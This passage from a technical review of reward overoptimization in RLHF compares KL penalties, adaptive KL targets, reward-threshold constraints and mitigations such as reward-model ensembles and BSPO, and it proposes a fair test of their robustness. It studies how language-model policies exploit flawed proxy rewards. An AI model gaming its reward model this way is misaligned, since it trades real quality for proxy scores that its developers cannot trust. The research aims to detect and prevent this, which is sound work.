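Only All-PPO strictly caps the reward. μ-PPO sets a minimum, but exceeding the threshold brings no benefit because extra reward usually requires more divergence from the reference policy. With a single reward model and a threshold above the reference policy's average reward, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO have the same best policy.

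PPO-SAT's pseudocode applies the squared penalty to individual rewards, which is a flaw in this setting because the intent reward is always 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.48, the penalty is 0.23 for a reply with the wrong intent and 0.27 for one with the right intent. The policy therefore gains slightly by getting the intent wrong, although the aim was to get it right 48% of the time. The Lagrangian methods avoid this because their constraints apply to the average reward.

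### The comparison with an adaptive KL controller

The PPO baseline already used Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive KL controller, with a starting weight of 0.2 and a target of 0.5. The experiment therefore compares reward constraints with a divergence target, not with a constant KL weight. The paper's formula measures divergence per token, so a 20-token reply at the target has a total divergence of about 10 nats.

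Each method trained for 128,000 steps with five seeds. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end, while All-PPO and PPO-SAT did worse than both. The graph covers scores from about 0.58 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the methods differ by at most about 0.1. The rewards behaved as intended. ξ-PPO held both near their thresholds, All-PPO kept both below, and μ-PPO met both minimums but let the intent reward keep rising, which may explain its slightly lower final score.

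Moskovitz and colleagues then trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds and unchanged settings. ξ-PPO was steadier, which suggests its results are more repeatable across training lengths. But one ξ-PPO run became unstable at about twice the original length, when its METEOR score dropped below the threshold and its evaluation score also fell.

ξ-PPO's advantage in long runs plausibly comes from holding proxy reward at a threshold, so that further training reduces divergence from the reference policy instead of raising the reward. With a divergence target, a policy can keep finding more proxy reward at the same distance from the reference policy, as happened in Ziegler and colleagues' longer runs. If overoptimization depends on proxy reward as well as on distance, the threshold protects better against training for too long.

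The evidence that constraints beat a well-chosen divergence target is much weaker. Moskovitz and colleagues tuned the baseline over 10 runs, as many as they used to find the proxy points, but those runs varied only the reward weights on METEOR and intent. The paper reports no sweep of the KL target. The target of 0.5, the starting KL weight of 0.2 and the 128,000 steps match the defaults for DailyDialog in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), whose code they built on. That paper varied the KL target, but for a different task, continuing film reviews.

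The 10 pairs of reward weights tried in tuning also covered only seven different balances between METEOR and intent. Four of the pairs weighted the two rewards equally and differed only in scale, from 0.25 each to 1 each. If a controller holds its target, multiplying both weights by the same factor changes nothing, because the controller adjusts β to match.

The controller may not have held its target, though. Each run had 100 rounds of 1,280 replies. If β changed once per round with Ziegler and colleagues' gain of 0.1, it could change by at most a factor of about seven over the run. In that case, the four equal pairs would have acted as a rough sweep of the KL weight. The paper doesn't plot the divergence or β during the baseline runs, which would show whether the controller held its target.

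The 10 runs without a KL penalty also showed the evaluation score rising and then falling as divergence grew, and Moskovitz and colleagues marked the peak on their graph. Without extra training, they could have used the divergence at that peak as a better target for the baseline, just as they used the reward measurements to set the thresholds.

### How precise the thresholds must be

Reward constraints also need tuning. With both thresholds 10% too low, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but leveled off at a lower evaluation score. The policy reached the easier thresholds early and spent the rest of training moving back towards the reference policy. With both thresholds 10% too high, the score was also lower, because training ignored the KL term and raised the rewards past the point where they were useful.

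A 10% error is large here because it moves the intent threshold from 0.48 to 0.43 or 0.53, while the graph of the single-reward intent runs covers only about 0.44 to 0.50. The result therefore shows that badly placed thresholds lower the score, but not how quickly it falls as thresholds move away from their best values. A useful test of tolerance would express the error as a fraction of the gain over the reference policy, or in standard deviations of the reward.

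Thresholds that are too high cause much the same failure as a divergence target that the policy can't reach. The multipliers keep growing towards their upper limit of 1, where the weight on the KL term is close to zero. This would be visible in a log of the multipliers, which would stay near 1 while the rewards remained below their thresholds.

Moskovitz and colleagues also ran ξ-PPO with the proxy points found for each reward separately, and it did worse than with the pair from the joint surface. This is direct evidence that a threshold may not transfer when the rest of the reward changes. A developer who adds a third reward model may therefore have to change the two old thresholds as well as find one for the new model.

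### Searching for thresholds within one run

Finding the thresholds took 10 training runs before the final one. To avoid these extra runs, Moskovitz and colleagues developed NM-PPO, which searches for the thresholds during a single run. It uses the Nelder–Mead method, which optimizes a function without needing its gradient.

With two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. For each pair, ξ-PPO trains until the policy reaches both thresholds, and the code then measures the evaluation score. The search replaces the worst pair with its mirror image on the other side of the triangle. If the new pair is better than all the others, the search tries a point further in the same direction. If it is worse, the search tries a point closer in, and if that fails too, it shrinks the whole triangle towards the best pair. (The paper's pseudocode writes the comparisons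 as if lower scores were better, so an implementation has to reverse the sign of the evaluation score.)

Three details kept the search from wasting training steps:

- The first triangle lies near the reference policy's own scores, because random starting thresholds often paired a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score, which no policy could reach.
- Each pair gets at most one eighth of the run. If the policy hasn't reached the thresholds by then, the code evaluates it where it is.
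- If a proposed pair is within 5% of one already tried, the code reuses the earlier score.

One NM-PPO run takes 256,000 steps and about 20 hours on a single GPU, while ten preliminary runs and a final ξ-PPO run take 1.4 million steps and about 90 to 110 hours. NM-PPO performed strongly despite less training. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested it with a third reward, BLEU, another measure of overlap with the real line. In that test, NM-PPO beat a PPO baseline with 15 tuning runs and used a third as many total training steps.

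The search saves training, but it still needs gold evaluations. If the limit of one eighth applies to each pair, a full-length run evaluates at least eight pairs. With human judges, telling a good pair from a poor one might take several hundred comparisons per policy, so eight evaluations could require several thousand. Nelder–Mead also depends on ranking the pairs correctly, so noisy evaluations can move the triangle in the wrong direction.

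The results depend on where the search starts and when it evaluates the policy. Some runs found the highest peak on the fitted surface, and others stopped at a lower one. In one run, the policy passed through a region of high scores on its way to the next threshold pair, but the search missed it because no evaluation was due. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that few pairs were reachable in this task, so the first triangle already had a moderate chance of containing a good one.

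A developer could use the same search to find a divergence target, κ. With only κ to choose, the triangle becomes two points on a line, and the search evaluates each proposed value when the policy reaches that divergence. Reward constraints are therefore not the only option that can be tuned within one run.

### Why the strict cap did worse

All-PPO tries to prevent overoptimization directly, by maximizing the rewards while constraining them not to exceed their proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues believe it did worse because the objective and the constraints conflict, which makes training oscillate.

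*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studies a minimal example. An agent repeatedly chooses between an action that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns 0, and must maximize its reward while keeping the average at or below 0.5. The net weight on the reward is 1 minus the multiplier. While this weight is positive, the agent always takes the rewarded action and breaks the limit, so the multiplier rises. Once the weight turns negative, the agent always avoids the reward, and the multiplier falls again. At a weight of exactly zero, every policy is equally good, so nothing keeps the agent at 0.5. In the experiment, standard training oscillated, and only the average over the whole run was correct.

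An average over training is of little use for a language model, because the developer needs one final policy. Averaging the parameters from different stages of training doesn't produce a policy with the average behavior. If training alternates between too much reward and too little, the final policy can therefore have either, depending on when training stops.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO are less prone to this because the KL divergence is their objective. For any fixed positive weight on the KL term, there is exactly one best policy, and it changes gradually as the multipliers change. A small overshoot then needs only a small correction. All-PPO has a KL controller too, but its β falls whenever the divergence is below the target, so the pull towards the reference policy can become weak. Even ξ-PPO's METEOR multiplier oscillated at times, although it had long stable periods in between.

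Averaging results over seeds can hide oscillation within a run. In *ReLOAD*, a simulated robot learned to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The average over seeds looked smooth, but a single run alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. A developer who uses learned multipliers should therefore plot each run's rewards and multipliers separately.

*ReLOAD* reduces the oscillation by updating both the policy and the multipliers with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, so that each update accounts for how the other is changing. For simple problems, *ReLOAD* proves that the final policy then converges, and that changing the update on only one side isn't enough in general. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies the same idea to RLHF with a minimum threshold for each of several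 rewards.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a constant penalty that applies only when the average cost is above its limit. This removes one source of oscillation, but the developer again has to choose a penalty weight.

A cap works more naturally on a quantity that the policy isn't also trying to maximize. *IR³* (2026) splits the learned reward into a part that reflects real quality and a part that comes from exploitable features. One of its methods uses an adaptive multiplier to cap the average of the second part. The cap then no longer opposes the main objective, but the method depends on separating the two parts correctly.

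### Several reward models

With one reward model, a threshold, a divergence target and a constant KL weight are three ways to select from the same family of policies. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, give the general result for several rewards. Among all policies whose average rewards equal the chosen thresholds, the one closest to the reference policy ρ has the form

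π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(λ₁r₁(x, y) + λ₂r₂(x, y) + …)

with one number λᵢ for each reward. (Extreme thresholds can require infinite values, but finite ones come as close as needed.) An ordinary penalized objective with reward weights αᵢ and KL weight β produces the same form, with λᵢ = αᵢ/β. Constant weights can therefore still reproduce the constrained policy, but β alone can't. Changing β or κ scales every λ up or down together and leaves the balance between the rewards as it was.

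An example with two correlated rewards shows how thresholds set that balance. Suppose that rewards A and B are jointly normal over the reference policy's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. The policy then gains λ_A + 0.5 λ_B in reward A and 0.5 λ_A + λ_B in reward B. The table shows the policy closest to the reference that gains 2 points in A under three conditions on B.

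| Condition on the gain in B | λ for A | λ for B | Gain in B | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 2.33 | −0.67 | 0.5 | 2.17 |
| At least 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.17 |

In the first row, B rises by 1 point even though its weight is zero, because answers that score well on A tend to score well on B. μ-PPO would allow this. ξ-PPO would give B a negative weight to bring it back to 0.5, as in the second row, which would increase the divergence. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether B's extra half point reflects real quality. Changing β could not turn one row's policy into another's, because the ratio of the two weights is different in each row.

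The example also suggests another explanation for ξ-PPO's lead over PPO. The search for proxy points set both the balance between the rewards and how far to optimize them. The baseline's tuning runs varied the balance but kept the KL target at 0.5, so a poorly chosen KL target could account for some or all of the lead.

Moskovitz and colleagues offer a different explanation, that adjusting the weights during training is better than fixing them, even at their best values. They note that in constrained problems, a policy trained with the best fixed weights may not satisfy the constraints. This happens when several policies are equally good under those weights, as in the two-action example. It doesn't apply to the theoretical optimum of ξ-PPO, because when the KL weight is positive, each set of weights has only one best policy. Learned weights could still help by correcting for differences between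 seeds or for unfinished training. Retraining with the multipliers fixed at their average values would test this.

A developer can calculate the weights before training. Khalifa and colleagues sample texts from the reference model, weight each one by exp(λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …), and adjust the λ values until the weighted average rewards match the thresholds. Ordinary RLHF can then use those values as constant weights. The calculation, like the similar one for a KL target, becomes unreliable far from the reference policy.

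Constraints save the most tuning when the threshold is a requirement the developer already knows. Girgis and colleagues specify limits as rates of behavior, such as breaking a rule in at most 1% of attempts, and the multiplier adjusts to the weight that meets the limit. The developer can choose such a limit without any gold evaluations, but always needs some to find a proxy point.

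## Designing a fair test of robustness

Controlled baselines and mitigations both have settings to choose, and adjusting one of them automatically doesn't make a method robust. A fair test measures how much gold reward each method loses when nobody retunes it. It also gives every method the same reward models, number of training runs and access to gold data.

### Measuring transfer with Φ

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define sensitivity as the score an algorithm loses when one setting has to serve everywhere. For a set of cases e and settings h, with Γ(e, h) as the normalized score,

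Φ = mean over e of [max over h of Γ(e, h)] − max over h of [mean over e of Γ(e, h)]

The first term is the average score after tuning separately for each case, and the second is the average score of the best single setting. Suppose setting A scores 1.0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, while setting B scores 0.6 and 0.9. Tuning for each case gives an average of 0.95. The best single setting is B, with an average of 0.75, so Φ is 0.20.

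Each case in Adkins and colleagues' study is a simulated robot. Because raw rewards differ by orders of magnitude between robots, they rescale the scores in each case so that the 5th percentile of all observed results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. In RLHF, a case would be one combination of reward model, reward scale, task and training length.

Normalizing by percentiles is awkward for studying overoptimization because the scale depends on how many collapsed runs the sweep contains. Suppose the reference policy has a gold reward of 0, the best policy 1 and collapsed policies −3. If enough runs collapse, the 5th percentile is −3, and normalization shrinks a real loss of 0.13 to about 0.03. Setting the reference policy to 0 and the best gold reward that any method reaches in each case to 1 gives a steadier scale. All methods must use the same two anchors.

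Two other details of the original procedure need changing. Adkins and colleagues score the average reward over all of training, which would partly hide a late collapse, so an RLHF test should score the final policy. They also drop settings that diverge in more than 10% of runs and average over the runs that didn't diverge. A test of overoptimization has to include failed runs because they are part of the result.

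*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio instead of a difference. It defines "retention" as the score of the best single setting divided by the score after tuning separately for each task. Across nine training tasks, the retention of four optimizers was between 41.5% and 65.5%. Muon had the highest score when tuned separately for each task, but NAdamW scored higher than Muon when each used one setting for all tasks. A ratio needs a meaningful zero, which raw gold reward lacks, so retention in RLHF should be calculated from the gain in gold reward over the reference policy.

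### Plotting performance against sensitivity

A method can have a low Φ because it works equally badly at every setting. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot the tuned score on the vertical axis and Φ on the horizontal, with the baseline at the center. They also draw a diagonal through the baseline along which both quantities rise equally. Since the tuned score minus Φ is the score of the best single setting, every method above the diagonal beats the baseline when both must use one setting everywhere. A method to the upper right of the baseline but below the diagonal beats it only if someone retunes the method for each case.

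They used the plot to study PPO with six kinds of normalization, some of which other researchers had recommended for making PPO easier to tune. The study covered 625 combinations of four settings on five simulated robots, with 200 runs of each combination, for more than 4.3 million runs. None of the six both raised the tuned score and lowered Φ.

All three ways of normalizing advantages raised both the score and Φ. Subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation raised the score by more than it raised Φ. The other two, which divide by the spread between high and low returns, raised Φ by more than the score, so they relied more heavily on tuning. Normalizing the policy's inputs may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

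Normalizing advantages raised Φ in these experiments, even though it removes some dependence on reward scale and might be expected to make tuning easier. A divergence target in KL control also removes dependence on reward scale, so whether it lowers Φ in practice needs to be measured. The five robots are very different from language models, although leaving out any one of them barely changed how the methods compared with plain PPO.

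Adkins and colleagues add a second measure because Φ doesn't show how many settings need tuning. This measure is the smallest number of settings that must be tuned for each case to keep 95% of the fully tuned score. For an adaptive controller, it would show whether tuning κ is enough or whether the starting weight and horizon also need tuning.

### Measuring tolerance and repeatability

Φ does not show why one setting works everywhere. The best value may stay the same across cases, or the score may hardly change around it. A sensitivity curve, which plots gold reward against the setting for a single case, helps separate these explanations. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend widening the range if the best value is at its edge and adding values where the curve changes sharply. They also warn that insensitivity is hard to demonstrate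 because it requires testing many values across a wide range.

Comparing the curves for β and κ requires a common unit. To create one, an experimenter can sweep β on a single reward model and record the average divergence and proxy reward at the end of each run. The divergences then serve as the values of κ to test, and the proxy rewards as the thresholds. On that reward model, one step along any of the three grids changes the policy by roughly the same amount. Tolerance is the average gold reward lost by moving one step from the best value.

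Repeatability is the spread in gold reward between seeds at one setting. Few studies run enough seeds to measure it. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, three seeds were too few to rank the methods. The average confidence interval across tasks narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five.

Comparing two spreads usually takes more seeds than comparing two averages. With five seeds per method, one standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times the other before a standard F test separates them at the 5% level. With 10 seeds the ratio is 2.0, and with 20 it is 1.6. Distinguishing a mitigation with a standard deviation of 1.2 points from one with 2.0 would take about 17 seeds per method.

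Standard deviations can also miss the pattern that matters most, in which a few runs collapse and the rest succeed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) found two groups of outcomes in one experiment, but the second appeared only with the tenth seed. It is useful to count collapsed runs separately as well.

The same study used three independent draws of training data, with eight seeds each. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data draw and unexplained differences between runs. Changing only the seed could therefore make an RLHF method look more repeatable than it is. Drawing new preference data and training a new reward model would test more, but the result would also include some transfer. Running several seeds with each of several reward models can separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the reward model.

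### The five arms

The test needs five arms, meaning versions of training that share the same prompts, reference policy and reward models.

| Arm | Settings to choose |
|---|---|
| Fixed weight | β |
| Adaptive target | κ |
| Reward constraint | threshold on proxy reward |
| Mitigation with a fixed weight | the mitigation's own setting and β |
| Mitigation with a controller | the mitigation's own setting and κ |

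Most papers compare only the mitigation at a fixed weight with the fixed-weight baseline. A fair test also runs the baseline with an adaptive KL target and with a reward constraint, to see whether control alone gives the same robustness. It then combines the mitigation with a controller. If the combination does no better than the controller alone, the mitigation isn't adding robustness beyond what the controller provides. If it does better than either one alone, a developer has reason to use both.

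The fixed-weight arm should use normalized rewards, and the reward threshold should be expressed in standard deviations above the reference policy's average reward. If the mitigation's paper used raw rewards, a sixth arm with raw rewards shows how much of the reported advantage came from not normalizing them.

Testing some mitigations also requires a comparison arm that reproduces a side effect of the mitigation. Reference Resets, for example, let the policy move further from its starting point over time. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tested a penalty that kept the original reference policy but divided β by the current iteration number. This penalty did better than a constant β but worse than Reference Resets, so a falling penalty explained only part of the gain.

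The arms that use KL control also need careful tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run with an adaptive controller began to lose reward midway through training. The policy had moved so far from the reference policy that the KL term dominated the reward. Outperforming such a run shows only that a mitigation is better than a badly tuned controller.

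An experimental arm can also fail to test the method it is named for. The second-best entry in Kasimbeg and colleagues' benchmark was nominally AdEMAMix, an optimizer with a slow extra momentum term. Its warmup lasted 500,000 steps, longer than any of the tasks ran, so the extra term never took effect and the entry was really a well-tuned AdamW. Similarly, an adaptive KL controller whose β barely changes is effectively a fixed-weight baseline.

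### Cases, runs and gold evaluations

Testing every combination of reward model, scale, task and training length would take a very large number of training runs. Starting from one case and changing one thing at a time takes fewer. A reasonable minimum is three reward models of different quality, one of them repeated with its scores doubled, and a second task, which makes five cases.

Doubling the scores also tests the adaptive controller. If the resulting policies change by more than noise, the controller isn't holding its target. The fixed weight on normalized rewards needs no new runs here, because normalization cancels the doubling.

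The final runs can test robustness to training length without separate cases if they train for twice as long as the tuning runs, with gold reward measured at both lengths. Measuring at both lengths matters particularly for the reward constraint, because in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, gold reward kept changing while the constraint held proxy reward near its threshold.

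Patterson and colleagues advise testing the same number of hyperparameter combinations for every algorithm, even when one has more hyperparameters to tune. If the fixed-weight arm gets six values of β, a mitigation with two hyperparameters gets six combinations, such as three strengths with each of two weights. This limit is fair because extra hyperparameters mean more work for whoever uses the mitigation. The developer can reduce that work by keeping less important hyperparameters at one value throughout. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) gives some support for this. For three algorithms with 9 to 12 hyperparameters each, the three most important in an environment typically accounted for 71% to 86% of the measured sensitivity.

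Approaches given the same number of runs can still use different amounts of gold data. Moskovitz and colleagues gave each approach 10 preliminary runs, but finding the proxy points meant measuring the evaluation score periodically during each run, whereas picking the best of 10 finished runs needs only one measurement per run. A fair budget should fix the number of runs, the number of measurements per run, and the size of each evaluation, since small evaluations are unreliable. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

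The result may depend on the tuning budget. Kasimbeg and colleagues sampled 100 settings for each optimizer, then repeatedly drew k of them at random and kept the best. DiLoCo, which rarely failed, was ahead when k was five or less, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it at larger k. The same calculation can be done on the runs of an RLHF sweep without further training. A claim that a method "needs less tuning" may hold for a developer who can do three runs but not for one who can do twenty.

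Noise inflates Φ. Choosing the best of several noisy results makes the winner look better than it is, and this error is larger in the first term of Φ, which picks a winner in each case, than in the second, which picks one winner from averages. If six settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 0.1, then with three cases Φ averages about 0.05, even though its true value is zero. The inflation is larger for an arm that varies more between seeds, so poor repeatability can look like poor transfer.

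Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing the settings in one set of runs and scoring them in a second set with new seeds, which removes the upward bias in the reported scores. The scores can still understate what the best setting would achieve, because the setting chosen in the first set may not be the best one. Repeating the selection many times on resampled runs shows how much the choice varies.

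The new runs should also use new prompts, although reusing the tuning prompts may not do much harm. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared choosing settings on validation data with choosing them on the test data. In 20 of 24 combinations of network and benchmark, the average advantage from using the test data was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When the budget is tight, adding seeds is probably more useful than adding held-out prompts.

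With five arms, five cases, six settings and two seeds, the tuning stage takes 300 runs. The second stage needs at most 10 policies per arm, one for each case at that case's best setting and one for each case at the best single setting. With five new seeds and double-length runs, this stage is equivalent to 500 more tuning runs. At the speed of Ono and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter experiments, the total is about 3,300 hours on an eight-GPU machine, or two weeks on ten such machines. A developer without this much compute can drop the second task or some of the settings, but should then limit its claims accordingly.

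Giving each method the same seeds, data and starting policy makes the comparison more precise without extra compute. Patterson and colleagues recommend calculating the difference between two methods separately for each seed and putting a confidence interval around the average difference. If a seed happens to produce a poor reward model, it lowers both scores, so its effect on the difference largely cancels out.

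### An invented example with three reward models

An example with three reward models shows what Φ can reveal. Gold reward follows the curve x(1 − ln x), where x is the square root of the ratio of the divergence to its best value, so gold reward peaks at 1 for every model. Proxy rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, which gives a divergence of σ²/(2β²). Models A and B rank answers equally well, but B's scores are twice as spread out. Model C's scores have the same spread as A's, but C stays reliable up to a larger divergence.

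| Reward model | σ | Gold peak (nats) | Score with β = 0.24 | Score with κ = 21 nats | Score with threshold 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| B | 2 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| C | 1 | 64 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Average | | | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Φ | | | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Each column uses the best single value for that kind of setting. The threshold is in raw points above the reference policy's average. Tuning for each model separately would give 1 in every case, so Φ is 1 minus the average.

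At β = 0.24, the policy moves 9 nats with A and C but 35 nats with B, so this compromise weight stops the policy too early for C and too late for B. A target of 21 nats has the same effect with A and B, and almost all of its remaining loss comes from C, which peaks at a different KL. The raw threshold moves the policy 32 nats with A and C and 8 nats with B.

If all three models had σ = 1, the best weight would be 0.15, the best target 21 nats and the best threshold 6.5. Φ would be 0.04 with each of these settings. The controller therefore removes only the loss caused by reward scale, not the loss caused by the difference between 16 and 64 nats.

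Leaving out one model at a time gives the same explanation. Without B, Φ is 0.06 for all three settings. Without C, it is zero for the target and 0.06 for the other two.

The fixed weight can also perform best. Suppose A and B both have σ = 1 and C has σ = 2. A weight of 0.18 then moves the policy 16 nats with A and B and 64 nats with C, exactly to each peak, so Φ is zero. Φ is still 0.04 for the target and rises to 0.13 for the raw threshold. This case is plausible because training on comparisons widens the gap between scores when a reward model can predict the choices confidently, so a better model may have both a larger spread and a later peak. A test that changes only the scale will favor the controller, so the cases must include reward models that differ in quality.

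The results also depend on how many settings are tried. With only three values per arm, matched on model A to give 4, 16 and 64 nats, Φ becomes 0.18 for the weight, 0.05 for the target and 0.10 for the threshold. The order stays the same, but the controller's lead over the fixed weight grows from 0.09 to 0.13 because the weights tried no longer include a good compromise.

### Deciding whether an advantage is cancelled

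Each sense of robustness has its own loss: the standard deviation between seeds for repeatability, the score lost by moving one grid step from the best value for tolerance, and Φ for transfer. Before running the test, the experimenter chooses m for each loss, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The mitigation has an advantage to explain only if its loss is clearly more than 2m below the fixed-weight baseline's. If it is, the experimenter applies the rules below in order, using confidence intervals for the differences.

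1. The advantage is **cancelled** if the interval for the controlled baseline's loss minus the mitigation's lies entirely below m.
2. It is **intact** if the interval for the fixed-weight baseline's loss minus the controlled baseline's lies entirely below m, so that control made no useful difference.
3. It is **reduced** if both of those intervals lie entirely above zero.
4. Otherwise the test is undecided.

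The first rule is deliberately strict and requires the interval to exclude any advantage large enough to matter. Failing to find a significant difference between the controlled baseline and the mitigation is not enough, because a test with two seeds would rarely detect a real difference.

Suppose a mitigation in the example had a Φ of 0.03, with m = 0.02 and very narrow intervals. Its advantage over the fixed weight would be 0.10. Using the divergence target as the baseline instead would reduce that advantage to 0.01, which is below m and so wouldn't count. Using the raw reward threshold would reduce it to 0.03, which would still count. With σ = 1 throughout, the fixed weight's Φ would be 0.04, so the mitigation's advantage over even the fixed weight would be only 0.01.

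Each sense of robustness needs its own verdict, because a controller can succeed in one and fail in another. For example, it might make results similar across seeds while κ still needs retuning for every reward model. The experimenter should also choose which controlled arm to use in advance, because running both and reporting the better one gives the baseline twice as many settings.

Each verdict should be reported with the tuned scores. If the mitigation has a higher tuned score, no improvement in Φ can remove that advantage. If a controlled baseline has a lower Φ but also a lower tuned score, a developer may still prefer the fixed weight. Resampling seeds gives intervals that apply only to these particular reward models, so repeating the analysis with each reward model left out in turn is a useful check on whether the verdict depends on a single model.

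### Errors that distort the test

An arm tested at a single setting has a Φ of exactly zero, however poor that setting is. A narrow search range has a similar but weaker effect, so a mitigation tried at three similar strengths will look robust beside a KL weight swept over a factor of 200. Leaving the baseline at its default is the opposite error. Patterson and colleagues describe a new algorithm that seemed far better than DQN, a standard method, on a simulated lunar landing task, but retuning DQN for that task greatly improved its result. They suggest giving baselines a slight advantage because researchers always know their own method best.

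Comparing methods at equal KL can mislead. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without affecting either proxy or gold reward. A small, targeted change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL. The result can also depend on which KL is chosen for the comparison. Suppose gold reward peaks at 1.00 for both methods, at 16 nats for the baseline and 64 nats for a mitigation. The baseline leads by 1.00 to 0.85 at 16 nats, and the mitigation leads by 1.00 to 0.61 at 64 nats. Each method should therefore run at its own best setting, with the full curves shown alongside.

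A comparison is unfair if the controller's target is chosen with gold data that the mitigation doesn't get. If an experimenter finds the gold peak for each reward model and sets κ there, the controller will look excellent beside a mitigation run at its published default, but the result shows the value of the gold data rather than of the controller. The bias can favor the mitigation instead when its default came from earlier experiments on the same gold model, so those experiments count towards its budget.

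Ensembles that subtract a penalty for disagreement and shaping functions with a ceiling both change the spread of the reward scores, so with a fixed β they also change how far the policy moves. With reward model B at β = 0.15, for example, the policy moves 89 nats and scores 0.34. Halving all of the reward model's scores reduces the movement to 22 nats and raises the policy's score to 0.98, although the reward model is no better at ranking answers. To remove this effect, a test can normalize the reward after applying the mitigation, or compare the mitigation plus a controller against the controller alone.

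An ensemble of three reward models has three times the capacity of a single model of the same size, so researchers often use smaller members. If the ensemble then does badly, the smaller members could be the cause. Ono and colleagues checked this by replacing three 410-million-parameter members with three 1-billion-parameter ones, the same size as the single reward model in their method. The ensemble's win rate stayed at about 6%, which ruled out member size as the explanation.

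## What published comparisons show

Four studies published between 2023 and 2026 compare mitigations with a KL-penalty baseline in enough detail to show how much the result depends on the KL weight. None of the four gave the baseline a divergence target, and only one tested a reward constraint. Moskovitz and colleagues did use an adaptive KL controller, but they compared it with reward constraints, not with an ensemble or another mitigation. The four studies therefore mostly compare mitigations with constant KL weights, and their results depend heavily on how well the researchers chose those weights.

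### Ensembles with a small penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy against proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. In many experiments they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

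The experiments tested two cautious ways of combining the five reward models' scores. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores. Suppose four models give an answer 2 points and the fifth, which the policy has learned to exploit, gives it 7. The plain average is 3, the worst case is 2, and with λ = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is 1.

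Without a KL penalty, both cautious ensemble rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. With a KL weight of 0.01, they prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which significantly reduced gold reward. This twentyfold difference makes the ensembles look much easier to tune than they were, because it compares the weights needed to stop gold reward from ever falling, not the weights that give the best policy. When Coste and colleagues chose the weight that gave each method its best final gold reward, they chose 0.01 for single reward models as well as for both ensembles.

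The ensembles still did better at those best weights. Answers from the uncertainty-weighted policy beat answers from the single-model policies about 60% of the time with clean labels and 63% with noisy ones. This doesn't mean that the ensembles needed less tuning.

The sweep of KL weights gives some evidence of tolerance. Both cautious ensembles matched or beat the single models at every weight, and their lead was largest at small weights, so a developer who set the penalty too low would have lost less with an ensemble. Extending a run with a weight of 0.01 from 3,000 to 10,000 steps also gave evidence of repeatability across training lengths, because the ensembles stayed close to their best gold reward. Most of the sweeps used one seed, although the single-model results were averaged over five reward models.

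The ensemble's settings needed little tuning. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and an ensemble of four members did about as well as one of five, but three members did noticeably worse.

Coste and colleagues measured divergence as half the squared log ratio, which is a biased estimate, so a value of 150 on their graphs does not correspond to a target of 150 nats for a controller that uses k1. They also found that reward models differing only in their seed could behave differently under best-of-n sampling. Sampling did not overoptimize the reward model with the highest validation loss, but it did overoptimize others with lower losses. A target that suits one reward model may therefore be wrong for a copy retrained with a different seed, and comparing their validation losses won't show whether it is.

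### Behavior-supported policy optimization

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), the method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, penalizes answers that the reward model has no data on, regardless of their distance from the reference policy. Its reward model has a second output, which learns to predict the next token in the preference data used to train the reward model. If that output gives a token a probability below 0.0001, BSPO treats the token as unsupported and sets the estimated value of choosing it to −15, which is meant to be lower than the value of any supported choice, so PPO learns to avoid it. BSPO does not penalize a token that is rare under the reference policy but common in the preference data, whereas a KL penalty would discourage it.

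The paper's first experiment tested whether unsupported tokens mark the answers on which reward models fail. Answers from three PPO runs were each paired with the starting model's answer to the same prompt, and the proxy's preference was compared with the gold model's. The two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs with supported answers but only 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew during training.

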